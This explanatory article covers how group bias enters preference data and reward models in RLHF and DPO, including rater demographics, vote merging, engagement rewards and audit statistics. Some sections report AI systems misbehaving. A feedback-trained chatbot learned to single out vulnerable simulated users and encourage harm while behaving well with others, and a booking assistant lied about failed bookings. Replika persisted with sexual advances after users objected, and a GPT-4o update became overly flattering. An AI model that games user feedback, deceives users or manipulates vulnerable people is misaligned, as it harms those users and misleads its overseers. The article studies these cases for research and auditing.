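# Bias in preference data and in reward labels built from users' judgements

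## How people's ratings become a reward signal

Preference data are records of which AI answers people liked better than others. Developers use them to turn a language model that only continues text into an assistant that answers questions usefully and politely. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, and the developer fits a separate model to predict their choices, then trains the assistant to write answers that this model scores highly. Here, "rater" means anyone whose judgement of an AI answer becomes training data, whether a hired contractor, a volunteer or a user pressing a thumbs-up button.

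Raters disagree, and some of the disagreement correlates with their gender, religion or experience. When a developer merges many ratings into one label, the label can reflect the larger group's prejudices, as well as its tendency to rate harassing content as harmless or to prefer answers that go along with harassment. Training then builds these biases into an assistant that may talk to millions of people.

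### One preference pair, from prompt to trained model

Suppose a user tells an assistant that a colleague remarked on her body in a meeting and everyone laughed, and she asks what to make of it. The developer has the model write two replies. Reply A jokes along, while Reply B objects to the remark and suggests what she might do about it. The prompt, the two replies and a record of which reply was preferred make up a preference pair.

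*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides the process into four steps: raters compare outputs, the developer merges the judgements wherever several raters saw the same output, the merged judgements go into a reward model, and the reward model guides the assistant's training. If three of five raters prefer output A to output B, a dataset built by majority rule records "A over B" and omits the two votes for B. Other rules keep more of the split. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns against treating such a record as ground truth, like a label in a mathematical dataset. People make these judgements under instructions, in a cultural context and often in a hurry, and two reasonable raters may differ.

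The standard early example of turning people's ratings into a reward signal is InstructGPT, which OpenAI described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). A team of about 40 contractors ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, so each ranking produced 6 to 36 pairs. The contractors agreed about 73 percent of the time, so two of them would have given opposite labels on more than a quarter of comparisons.

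The reward model is usually a language model with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number, the reward r. To connect rewards with choices, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If A and B have equal rewards, the formula gives each a 50 percent chance of being preferred. If A leads by one point, its chance is 73 percent, and a two-point lead raises that to 88 percent. For each pair, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigned to the recorded choice. The loss does not depend on why the raters made that choice. If they chose A over B and A is ahead by one point, the loss is 0.31. If B is ahead by one point, the loss is 1.31, and the fitting procedure raises A's reward and lowers B's. It repeats this over all the pairs until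 the average loss stops falling. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), another textbook, describes this as logistic regression on reward differences, and adds that the formula is useful because it gives a simple loss, not because it captures every reason why preferences vary.

In the last step, the assistant writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes the assistant more likely to write answers like those that scored well. Developers add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, because the reward model only roughly approximates people's judgements. In early work on summaries, OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* reported that training too hard to raise the reward model's scores eventually made the summaries worse.

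The strength of the penalty, usually written β, can greatly affect how much training amplifies bias in the ratings. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the ideal solution, in which each answer's starting probability is multiplied by exp(r/β), where r is its reward, and the results are rescaled to sum to one. If replies A and B start out equally likely, a reward gap of 0.4 in A's favour corresponds to a 60 percent preference for A. With that gap, the trained assistant gives A about 1.5 times as often as B at β = 1, and about 55 times as often at β = 0.1. Real training only approximates this optimum, but it can still turn a modest preference among raters into near-uniform behaviour.

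### Only differences in reward count

Adding ten points to the scores of both replies has no effect, because the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the gap between them and the rescaling in the last step cancels any amount they share. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) states that two reward functions imply the same preference probabilities and the same optimal trained model if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt. InstructGPT's developers chose a zero point by shifting the scores so that answers written by their contractors averaged zero.

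A reward of 3 for reply A is high or low only relative to the reward for reply B to the same prompt. Suppose an auditor looking for bias changes the woman in the prompt to a man, and A's reward drops by a point. The drop may mean nothing, since B's reward may have dropped just as far, so the auditor needs to check whether the gap between the two rewards changed.

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, goes further, claiming that any two reward models with the same rankings will train a language model to the same result. This claim looks too strong for the penalized training described above. Doubling every gap in reward leaves the ranking unchanged but makes the assistant lean more strongly towards A, exactly as halving β would.

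### The same pairs without a reward model

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, skips the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues take the ideal solution and run it backwards: if rewards determine the trained model's probabilities, then those probabilities reveal the rewards. An answer's implied reward is β times the logarithm of a ratio, namely its probability under the model in training divided by its probability under the starting model. There is also a leftover term that is expensive to compute, but it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts B from A. What remains goes straight into the Bradley-Terry formula:

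P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × [log(p(A)/p₀(A)) − log(p(B)/p₀(B))]))

Here p is the probability under the model in training and p₀ the probability under the starting model. The loss is the same as before. Each update makes the winning answer more likely and the losing one less likely, and the change is larger for pairs that the current model orders wrongly. With β = 0.1, a model that has already doubled A's probability and halved B's still gives the recorded choice only a 53 percent chance, so the loss keeps pushing their probabilities further apart.

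A model trained with DPO learns whatever biases the labels contain. Coyne notes that DPO omits the last two of his four steps but that nearly all of his analysis still applies, and Liu and colleagues point out that it keeps the assumption of a single score behind everyone's preferences. DPO is slightly less convenient to audit because there is no standalone reward model to query. An auditor has to work out the implied rewards by comparing the trained model with its starting point, which requires access to both.

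### How much developers still use human preferences

In 2026, human preference labels are one of several inputs to training. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 lists "preference selection" among the tasks of its paid crowd workers, although it describes the goal of this stage of training as matching the values in a written constitution. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) lists human-preference data for the Gemini 3 Pro family alongside instruction data and reinforcement learning data, but does not give the amount of each. Google also offers preference tuning to customers. Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* describes an input file of prompts, each with a preferred and a dispreferred response.

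Other reward signals have replaced human ratings where they suit the task. The developers of Mellum 2 used only rewards that a program can check. According to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), every training prompt had an unambiguous test of correctness, so they could avoid a reward model whose noise might overwhelm the training. For open-ended answers, *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria that an AI judge applies one by one. This method depends heavily on the judge. AI feedback is much cheaper than human feedback, and Coyne cites early studies in which it did about as well or better on benchmarks.

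Some developers take their rewards from a reward model that someone else trained. In one training stage, *Rufus-Air* (2026) uses 75,815 prompts from HH-RLHF, a public human-preference dataset, but does not train on the human labels. All the rewards for that stage come from Skywork, an open reward model. Developers who do this inherit any biases in the reward model and cannot easily tell whose judgements those biases came from.

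None of this removes the problem for the harassing remark, because no program can check whether B is the better reply. Either raters or an AI judge must decide, and the AI judge learned what counts as harassment from human writing and, quite possibly, from earlier rounds of human preferences.

### Where group bias gets in

Group bias can come from which raters are chosen, how their ratings are combined, and what the reward model adds when it scores answers that nobody rated.

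InstructGPT's contractors were mostly English-speaking people living in the United States or Southeast Asia, and OpenAI chose them partly for their agreement with its own researchers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports a test of whether the reward model worked for other people. The team split the raters into five groups, trained on four and predicted the preferences of the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6 percent on the group left out, against 72.4 percent on raters whose data was used in training. The small drop is somewhat reassuring, but all five groups came through the same hiring process, so the test is weak evidence about people whom that process would never have reached.

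Fitting a reward model merges raters' preferences even when nobody takes a vote. To save money, OpenAI had just one contractor label each comparison for most of the InstructGPT data, so there was usually no split to resolve. Raters can still disagree across similar prompts, however. A standard reward model gives an answer one score no matter who is reading, so when one rater prefers a joke and another, on a similar prompt, prefers an objection, the fitted scores have to be a compromise between them. Liu and colleagues attribute this problem to the formula's assumption that all raters share one preference mechanism. When they don't, the fitted rewards can be biased and the assistant can end up poorly matched to its target population, the people whose judgements the labels are meant to represent.

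How a reward model will generalize is harder to predict. The raters in OpenAI's summary project tended to prefer longer summaries, and the trained models drifted until they were writing the longest summaries allowed. The same models, trained with feedback on Reddit posts alone, also wrote excellent summaries of news articles. Reward models are useful because they generalize beyond their training examples, but the raters' biases can generalize too. A reward model fitted to a few hundred pairs in which the joking reply won might come to favour a light tone everywhere, including in replies to a user who describes a stalker.

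The reward model may also inherit bias from the language model it starts as, which was trained on a large amount of human text. When Elle tested seven open reward models, they rewarded stereotyped answers in some cases, though the stereotypes varied from model to model. The models were more consistent on survey questions, where they favoured some groups' opinions over others' in much the same order. Results like these show that a finished reward model is biased, but not whether the bias came from the raters, the merging of their ratings or the underlying language model.

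### Outnumbered or prejudiced

Two different faults can produce the same bad label, and they need different repairs.

Suppose 100 raters judge the pair, and 20 of them have been harassed at work. All 20 choose B. Of the other 80, 60 choose A because they don't think the remark is serious. A wins by 60 to 40, and the raters with the most experience of harassment are outvoted because there are few of them. If the developer recruits more raters who have been harassed, until they make up half the pool, and everyone judges as before, A's share falls to 37.5 percent and B wins. Giving their votes more weight would have the same effect.

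Now suppose the woman in the story wears a headscarf. In every recorded group, 60 percent of raters choose A, so A again wins 60 to 40, though most of these same people choose B when the story leaves out the headscarf. This time recruiting or reweighting doesn't help, because every mixture of the groups gives 60 percent. Even a perfectly representative sample of a prejudiced population will reproduce the prejudice. The developer has to change what raters see, change their instructions, or decide that some judgements should not count.

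Merged labels don't distinguish these cases because the totals are identical. Detecting the first requires ratings that record the rater's group, while detecting the second requires pairs that differ only in who the target is.

The early proposals from OpenAI mostly address the first fault. The InstructGPT team suggested giving more weight to raters from a minority group when a text disproportionately affects that group, and the summary project's team recommended hiring raters from the groups that a technology will affect. Coyne adds that the case for such weighting is weak if raters merely stand in for the developer's own judgement, and stronger if they supply evidence about harm or speak for the public. These proposals work only if the group that gains weight judges the matter better. A small group can hold prejudices too, and extra weight would then make the label worse. The faults also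 occur together when the larger group is more hostile to the target. Adding raters from the smaller group then shifts the totals but leaves the hostility in the data.

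## Choosing the source of ratings: hired raters, volunteers or live users

Recruiting more raters with experience of harassment helps only if the developer can reach such people and knows which raters they are. Hired raters, volunteers and live users differ in both respects. A company that hires raters can choose them, ask about their backgrounds and give them instructions, but it pays for every judgement. Volunteers work for free and often care about the result, but they tend to come from the community that heard about the project. Live users judge answers to their own questions, for free and in enormous numbers, but many never vote, and a vote seldom comes with a record of who cast it.

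### Hired raters

PRISM is probably the best-documented pool of people paid to rate chatbot answers. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, through Prolific, a website for paid research tasks. Each person filled in a survey, chatted with several language models and rated the replies on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a score from 1 to 100. The dataset has 8,011 conversations with 21 models and 68,371 scored replies.

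Every score is linked to a pseudonymous ID, which is linked to the rater's age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, employment, and countries of birth and residence. An auditor can therefore split the ratings by religion, for example, long after the team collected them. The standard demographic questions did not cover experience of harassment, so comparing raters with and without that experience would require a new survey.

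Kirk and colleagues report that even this pool skews White, Western and educated, and everyone in it speaks English. Outside the UK and the US, most Prolific workers live in Europe and North America, so the team ran 33 separate country studies with quotas to keep countries with many active workers from dominating the sample. The team also wanted census-matched samples from the UK and the US, which shifted the whole dataset back towards those two countries.

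Quotas balance a sample only on the attributes they cover. *Chain of Alignment* (2024), a study of how to bring the public's wishes into model training, used Prolific to recruit a sample matched to American adults by age, gender and political party. The sample was 69 percent White, against 58 percent in the census figures, and 6 percent Hispanic, against 19 percent. Protestants made up 31 percent instead of 46. The participants were also more optimistic about AI than the public. A developer worried about how raters treat a woman in a headscarf could easily mistake this sample for a balanced one because it roughly met its quotas.

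Kirk and colleagues also tested whether the make-up of a pool matters to the model's eventual users. They had random groups of participants pick the model with the highest average rating, then checked how other participants had rated it. In the US sample, groups of 100 White people picked models that did better with the population as a whole than those picked by representative groups of 100, but non-White participants were worse off. A developer who looked only at the average would have preferred the all-White pool. The experiment is only suggestive about reward models, because it had participants choose among finished models and used a sample of a few hundred people, but fitting a reward model does not obviously prevent the same problem.

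The pool of raters also affects which prompts enter the dataset. PRISM's participants chose their own topics, and women and non-binary people raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men did. A pool with few women and non-binary people will probably yield fewer prompts on these subjects, as well as fewer votes from these groups.

### Harassment labels with no record of the raters

Developers can also start from labels that other researchers collected. *Social Bias Frames* (2019) introduced 150,000 annotations of social media posts, covering whether a post is offensive, which group it targets and what stereotype it implies. *Everyone's Voice Matters* (Wan, Kim and Kang, 2023) counts it among several datasets with mostly White raters. Three people rated each post. In one example, a post presents abortion, contraception and feminism as parts of a plan to shrink the population. Two White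 women voted "inoffensive", a Hispanic woman voted "offensive", and the merged label is "inoffensive". One post can't show that ethnicity caused the disagreement, but researchers need the raters' details to investigate whether it did.

With so few raters per item, a small group is usually absent altogether. If a group makes up a share p of the pool and the developer assigns n raters at random, the chance that nobody from the group rates a given item is approximately

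(1 − p)ⁿ

If a group makes up 10 percent of the pool and each item gets three random raters, 73 percent of items will have no rater from the group. Group members will cast two or more of the three votes on fewer than 3 percent of items. Each item would need 29 random raters to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one member. Reserving one place per item for the group requires far fewer raters, but the developer has to know who belongs to it.

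Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025), in *Web(er) of Hate*, surveyed 135 hate-speech datasets in 36 languages, including some on harassment and cyberbullying, and found that 78 were published without rater demographics. The rest mostly give age, gender and language. Only seven include the raters' prior experience with the subject matter, social media or online abuse, which is arguably the attribute that matters most here.

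Simple majority was the most common rule for merging ratings in the survey, used for 48 datasets. For another 27, extra raters settled disputes. Eight teams held meetings, and nine threw out items on which raters disagreed. If a team publishes only the majority label, later reweighting cannot recover the lost votes.

### Who rates for the large developers

Some developers used to publish tables of their raters' backgrounds. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), on DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow, includes one, which lets readers see how narrow the pool was. All the raters lived in the United Kingdom and spoke English as their first language, 81 percent were White, and 54 percent were women.

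The public knows more about what hired raters did in 2026 than about who they were. In *Inside 'Project Lily'*, an investigation for the news site 404 Media based partly on leaked documents, Cox (2026) reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations. A contractor reads a user's prompt, summarises what the user seems to want, then rates and critiques several replies.

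ChatGPT has more than 900 million users, so each contractor stands in for many people. To check for group bias, an outsider would need to know the contractors' countries, languages and backgrounds, how many of them judge each reply, and how OpenAI combines their ratings. Contractors also have to guess what a stranger wanted. If a user describes a colleague's remark about her body, a contractor who thinks such remarks are trivial may summarise her message as a request for reassurance and rate a joking reply on that basis.

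*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) points out that if an AI judge replaces the contractors, the judge and whoever writes its prompt make the decisions instead of the people who contribute data.

### Volunteers

OpenAssistant was an attempt to build an open alternative to companies' private data. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes how more than 13,500 volunteers wrote, labelled and ranked messages in 35 languages, producing 461,292 quality ratings. The volunteers were not selected through a hiring process.

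The volunteers were still not a representative group. Kilcher and colleagues give the share of men as 89.1 percent and the median age as 26. These figures appear to come from a survey that the team announced on the project's Discord server. The 270 people who answered were about 2 percent of the volunteers, and the team acknowledges that the method favoured people who were active on Discord at the time. The true share of men could be quite different. But if the volunteers had included equal numbers of men and women, men would have had to be about eight times as likely as women to answer, which seems unlikely.

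A small number of very active volunteers also contributed a large part of the data. A pool can therefore look varied while most of its labels come from a few similar people, so developers should report demographics per judgement as well as per person. The project's website awarded points for contributions and ranked volunteers on leaderboards. Part of the reward for writing a reply depended on how highly other volunteers ranked it, which presumably encouraged people to write what this group liked.

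Publicity also shaped the pool. The project began among English-speaking machine-learning enthusiasts, and Kilcher and colleagues attribute the large number of Spanish messages to well-known figures in the Spanish-speaking machine-learning community. Second-hand descriptions can get even a pool's main languages wrong, so it is worth checking the dataset's own documentation. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* lists German as the second-largest language, at 20 percent, and Spanish at 10 percent, whereas Kilcher and colleagues report that English and Spanish dominate.

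### Live users, and those who never vote

A thumbs-up on a single reply is the most direct signal from live users. It rarely yields a preference pair, because the user has usually seen just one answer. Developers can instead train a reward model to predict the vote, or use Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), a relative of DPO that learns from single answers marked good or bad. App-store ratings are much coarser, since one score covers the whole product rather than a single reply. Engagement signals don't require an opinion, because the developer records whether the user wrote back, asked for another answer or returned the next day.

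Votes give a false picture of the users when satisfied and dissatisfied people vote at different rates. If a share s of users like a reply and vote at rate u, while the others vote at rate d, the positive share of the votes is

s × u / (s × u + (1 − s) × d)

Suppose a companion chatbot flirts with 1,000 users, of whom 300 like it. Ten percent of the 300 press thumbs-up. Of the 700 who dislike it, 2 percent press thumbs-down, and the others change the subject or close the app. The developer sees 30 thumbs-up and 14 thumbs-down, or 68 percent approval, although only 30 percent of users like the flirting. Then suppose half of the 700 delete the app. If the remaining users vote at the same rates, the next round brings 30 thumbs-up and 7 thumbs-down, and measured approval rises to 81 percent although the chatbot has not improved.

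These rates are invented, and in some products the angry users may well vote more. The developer can't tell from the votes alone whether they do. If women are more likely than men to leave over unwanted advances, the remaining votes will also lean towards men's judgement, and asking the remaining users about their demographics won't show how many women have left.

### Engagement as a reward: Chai

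Chai is an app on which people talk to characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, trained reward models on what its users did. They proposed three kinds of label:

- **Continuation:** a reply counts as engaging if the user sends at least K more messages. With K = 1, any response from the user is enough.
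- **Retry:** a reply counts as bad if the user asks the chatbot to generate a new one.
- **Stars:** a reply counts as good if the user gives it enough stars. The app asks for a star rating on 5 percent of replies.

The team could draw on 50 million partial conversations. In its early tests, the chatbot wrote four candidate replies each time, and the app showed the one with the highest reward. In experiments on live users, conversations were up to 70 percent longer than with a chatbot that had no reward model, and retention rose by more than 30 percent.

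Labelling all but the last K replies in a conversation as engaging clearly works as a measure of whether people keep talking, but it can miss whether they like what they read. Suppose a chatbot makes a sexual advance in reply 7 of a ten-reply conversation. The user objects, it persists in replies 8 and 9 while she objects again, and she leaves after reply 10. With K = 1, replies 7, 8 and 9 all count as engaging because she answered them, and only reply 10 gets a negative label. Setting K to 4 would mark all four replies as bad, but it would also mark down the last four replies of every pleasant chat.

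The people who stay also supply most of the labels. Chai's dataset has one row for each chatbot turn, so someone who stays for 50 turns supplies 50 labels, 49 of them positive when K = 1, while someone who leaves after two turns supplies one positive and one negative. A developer who uses such labels should expect them to fail to reflect harassment when it happens. This follows from the labelling rule and isn't evidence that Chai's chatbot harassed anyone.

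### What the Replika complaints show

Luka's companion chatbot Replika is the best-documented case of users complaining of harassment by a chatbot. In *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025) collected 154,315 English reviews of the app from Google Play, written between September 2017 and October 2023. They dropped very short and very long reviews and kept those with negative sentiment, which left 35,105. GPT-3.5 flagged 1,040 of these as complaints of sexual harassment, and 800 remained after human checks.

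The figure of 800 is a poor measure of how common the harassment was, because reviewers select themselves and the length limits removed about a third of the reviews before anyone looked for harassment. The content of the complaints is more informative. In 177 of them, users described persistent sexual behaviour, often after they had objected. Another 85 described failed safety measures, including stop commands, relationship settings and votes. The chatbot kept trying to start a relationship with one user who repeatedly downvoted its attempts. Twenty-one reviewers identified themselves as minors.

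In an undated post, *Creating a safe Replika experience*, Replika says it uses upvotes and downvotes to fine-tune its language model. It also acknowledges that when users upvote replies that agree with them, the model may learn to put likability above accuracy and agree too readily.

We can't tell from reviews whether votes caused the advances, and the company's post does not connect the two. Some users may have enjoyed sexual replies and upvoted them, and training may then have spread the behaviour to people who didn't want it, as one reviewer guessed.

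Some other explanations look at least as good. In 93 of the complaints, users described sexual or romantic messages that led to an offer of a paid subscription, so the advances may have been partly a sales technique. Namvarpour and colleagues also note that complaints surged around September 2022, when avatars gained the ability to send selfies, and reached their highest share of reviews in December 2022, when male avatars began to send erotic ones. Complaints fell sharply after Luka restricted sexual features. This timing suggests that product decisions contributed, but the app was already learning from user feedback by August 2021, so both could have played a role. Luka could test the effect of the votes by checking whether sexual replies earned more upvotes than other replies, and by comparing models trained with and without the votes.

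### When vulnerable users reward harm to themselves

The votes of a small group can do damage even when everyone else votes sensibly. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed this with simulated users. In one setting, a chatbot therapist talked with a second language model, which played a user with a problem such as a temptation to take drugs and rated each reply. According to the team's online summary, the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations in each round became thumbs-up examples and the lowest-rated sixteenth thumbs-down examples. The team trained the chatbot on these with KTO, then repeated the process with the new version.

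In one experiment with simulated users, some were gullible and others independent. Gullible users gave high ratings when the chatbot encouraged their harmful wishes. Even when only 2 percent of users were gullible, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background details and encouraged them to do harmful things, while behaving properly with nearly everyone else.

The gullible users' own ratings caused the harm. Good ratings from the other 98 percent didn't prevent it, because the chatbot could tell the two kinds of user apart. According to the online summary, the number of examples from vulnerable users matters more than their share. A large product could therefore have enough such examples to cause harm even if they were very rare. This also complicates the case for giving a vulnerable group's ratings more weight, since here that would have strengthened the reward for harming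 them.

Such behaviour does not show up in average scores. With 2 percent gullible users, the chatbot scored the same as before on standard tests of flattery and toxicity. An auditor who reads 100 random conversations from such a population has a 13 percent chance of seeing none with a gullible user. Mixing in safety data reduced the harm only a little, even when it made up 75 percent of the training examples. Using another AI model to filter out harmful conversations helped more but sometimes backfired. For example, a booking assistant that had learned to lie about failed bookings learned instead to talk users out of booking.

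Hired raters offer some protection against manipulation tailored to one person because, as Williams and colleagues point out, a model usually has no information about the contractor who will judge its answer. It can still learn tricks that work on raters in general. The protection weakens when raters chat with the model themselves, as PRISM's participants did. The simulated users in the Williams study may not resemble real users very closely, but its argument holds if even a small minority of real users resemble them.

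In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and withdrew it within days because it was too flattering and agreeable. OpenAI later wrote that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It did not separate the effect of the votes from the other changes, and its account is about flattery, not harassment or differences between groups. By 2026, according to Cox, OpenAI's contractors were training ChatGPT to flatter less, so hired raters were working against a tendency that users' votes had probably helped to create.

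### The minimum record

A dataset builder can add some of this information later, but usually cannot recover lost votes or unrecorded departures. The records below are roughly the minimum someone else would need to look for group bias.

| Record | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Each rater's original judgement, with its date | Merging the ratings again under another rule |
| A pseudonymous ID for each rater | Finding out whether a few people supplied most of the labels |
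| The source: hired, volunteer or live user | Comparing pools, and removing one if it proves unreliable |
| How raters joined, their pay, and any quotas | Judging who had no chance to take part |
| Language, country, and the attributes relevant to the task, including experience of harassment where that is the subject | Comparing groups, and matching the data to a target population |
| The instructions and context that raters saw | Separating raters' views from the developer's |
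| How many people declined, skipped an item or dropped out | Estimating whose judgements are missing |
| For live users, how many saw the reply, voted, and stopped using the product soon afterwards | Checking whether the votes reflect the users as a whole |

Raters should be free to leave personal questions blank, as they were in PRISM, and the dataset should distinguish a blank answer from a "no". Experience of harassment is sensitive information, and a combination of age, country and religion can identify someone in a small pool even without a name. A developer may need to publish only broad categories and keep the detailed records under restricted access. Deleting the detailed records would protect the raters' privacy but make it impossible to check whether the labels had been unfair to them.

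## Measuring whether groups judge harassment differently

If a dataset records who gave each rating, an auditor can check whether some groups mark more content as harmful than others do. For a fair comparison, raters from every group need to judge the same items, because averages can also differ when groups see different content. In PRISM, for example, women raised gender issues more often than men did, so they might mark more replies as harmful only because they had seen more harmful replies.

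### Setting up the comparison

To study the harassing remark in the meeting, a developer could show the prompt and its two replies, along with 19 similar items, to people with and without experience of harassment. The raters would also report their gender, age, religion and so on, because people who have experienced harassment may differ from others in these respects too. The developer would then fit a regression such as

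log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × G + u + v

Here p is the probability that a rater marks an item as harmful, and G is 1 if the rater has experienced harassment and 0 otherwise. The other attributes have terms of the same form as b × G. The effect u is how strict the rater is, and v is how bad the item is. Belonging to the group with G = 1 multiplies the odds, p / (1 − p), by exp(b), which is called the odds ratio.

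Leaving out u, the effect for each rater, can make chance differences between a few people look like differences between groups. POPQUORN is a dataset in which 262 people gave 13,036 ratings of how offensive some Reddit comments were. In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) repeated an earlier regression on this dataset, first with an effect for each comment only, then with effects for both comments and raters. Adding the rater effects barely changed the estimated differences between demographic groups, but the standard errors grew by a factor of about 3.5, and none of the differences remained statistically significant. The first version in effect treated 50 ratings from one strict person as ratings from 50 people. Similarly, *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) reports no significant effect of gender on labels for tweets once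 the regression allowed for differences between raters and between tweets.

This has a large effect on how many raters a study needs. If one person's judgements have a correlation of ρ after allowing for the items, then m ratings from that person are worth about

m / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

ratings from different people. The jump in POPQUORN's standard errors implies a ρ of roughly 0.24. At that value, 20 ratings from one person are worth 3.6 independent ones, and 50 are worth only 3.9. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between 40 and 50 percent, the developer needs about 385 independent ratings from each group. That means roughly 110 raters per group if each judges 20 items. Recruiting more people helps far more than giving each person more to do.

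The formula also assumes that a group is stricter by the same amount on every item, which is often wrong. In D3CODE, a dataset of toxicity ratings from several countries, Maurer and colleagues saw signs that women were harsher on comments containing prostitution-related slurs, although gender alone had no consistent effect. A developer who cares about harassment should therefore choose items about harassment, or let b differ between types of item.

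Another difficulty is that raters report their own attributes. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* that crowd workers sometimes misstate their backgrounds to qualify for more tasks. If the false answers are unrelated to how strictly people judge harassment, they make the groups look more alike than they are.

### Who calls a comment toxic

Much of the evidence on experience of harassment comes from one large survey, reported in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021). Kumar, Kelley and colleagues recruited 17,280 people in the United States through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. They rated 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan in random sets of 20. Five people rated each comment on a scale from "Not at all toxic" to "Extremely toxic".

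The five raters disagreed on 85 percent of the comments. This figure is higher than it would be for ordinary comments because the team picked many that a toxicity classifier had scored in the range where people disagree most. It also includes small differences, such as four people choosing "Not at all toxic" and one choosing "Slightly toxic".

For the regression, the team counted a rating of "Moderately toxic" or higher as toxic. The table gives some of the odds ratios, each with the other recorded traits held constant. The last column converts each ratio to a percentage, using a comment that 40 percent of the comparison group call toxic. The odds in that group are 0.4 / 0.6 = 0.67. For LGBTQ+ raters the odds are 1.64 times as high, or 1.10, which means 52 percent would call the comment toxic.

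| Raters | Comparison group | Odds ratio | Share calling the comment toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion very important to them | Religion not important | 1.84 | 55% |
| LGBTQ+ | Not LGBTQ+ | 1.64 | 52% |
| Have been a target of toxic content | Have not | 1.48 | 50% |
| Parents | Not parents | 1.33 | 47% |
| Aged 18–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.24 | 45% |
| Racial or ethnic minority | Not a minority | 1.13 | 43% |
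| Women | Men | 0.95 (not significant) | 39% |
| Have witnessed toxic content | Have not | 0.78 | 34% |

So personal experience of being a target makes about as much difference as sexual orientation, and much more than gender or ethnicity.

The result for witnesses is more surprising. Kumar and colleagues describe them at one point as people who regularly see others targeted, but they made up 77 percent of the sample, so they are close to the typical rater. The team hypothesizes that witnesses may have become desensitized or may be comparing each comment with worse ones they remember. People who don't mind rough talk may also spend more time where it is common. A survey that questions everyone only once cannot distinguish between these explanations.

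Participants answered the questions about their own experience after rating the comments. Someone who had just called many comments toxic might more easily remember being a target, which would inflate the 1.48. The same bias would also raise the ratio for witnesses, so it doesn't explain the 0.78.

Most people who have been targets of toxic content have presumably also witnessed it. The regression has no separate term for people with both experiences, so it multiplies the two ratios to give 1.16, or 44 percent for the comment in the table. These people are only slightly stricter than people with neither experience.

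Someone who rates many comments as toxic may not be good at recognising harassment. When Kumar and colleagues asked what kind of toxicity people saw, the religious participants stood out most for reporting profanity and threats. A developer who recruited strict raters regardless of why they were strict might get a reward model that penalises swearing but misses a politely worded sexual advance.

Maurer and colleagues reanalysed about 16 percent of this dataset, in three parts, with effects for both raters and comments. Only two rater characteristics had a clear effect in all three parts: whether the person was fine with seeing the comment, and whether they wanted it removed. This is weaker evidence against group differences than it looks, because both questions are nearly the same as whether the comment is toxic. If LGBTQ+ raters are more likely to want a comment removed, a regression that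 includes the wish to remove it will hide much of their difference from other raters. The method also shrinks small effects towards zero, and there were 1,652 candidate effects.

The original regression has no separate effects for raters and comments. But Kumar and colleagues modelled how many comments each participant called toxic and allowed for extra variation between participants, which partly makes up for this. They also had thousands of raters, so their larger ratios are much less likely than POPQUORN's to depend on a few unusual people.

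### Judging what a chatbot wrote

Social media comments are only a rough guide to how people judge an assistant's replies. *DICES Dataset* (2023) introduced safety ratings by a deliberately diverse set of raters. They judged a chatbot's last reply in conversations where people had tried to provoke it into saying something unsafe. The dataset has two parts, of 990 and 350 conversations. *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark that reuses the larger part, lists 173 raters for it, balanced by gender and between the United States and India, and an average of 72 responses per question. In the smaller part, 104 American raters each judged all 350 conversations, which is very close to the ideal design.

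*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) analyses both parts together, with 252 raters and 1,340 conversations. In one example, a user proposes looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully promises to be there when the user returns. Of 23 Black raters, 70 percent called the reply unsafe, compared with 36 percent of 25 White raters. The researchers chose this conversation to illustrate disagreement, so the gap is weak evidence about the average conversation.

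Across all the conversations, neither race nor gender alone had a clear effect, but combinations of the two did. South Asian women were considerably less likely than White raters of either sex to call a conversation safe, while East Asian women were 53.5 percent less likely than White men to call one unsafe. A developer who recorded both groups as "Asian women" might find no difference from White raters.

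The effect of race also depended on how severe experts considered the conversation. The estimated chance that an Indigenous rater would label a conversation "unsafe" rose from 20 percent for benign conversations to 53 percent for extreme ones. For White raters, it rose by only 11 percentage points. The estimate for Indigenous raters is a reason to recruit more of them, but it is not reliable enough to use because there were only 10.

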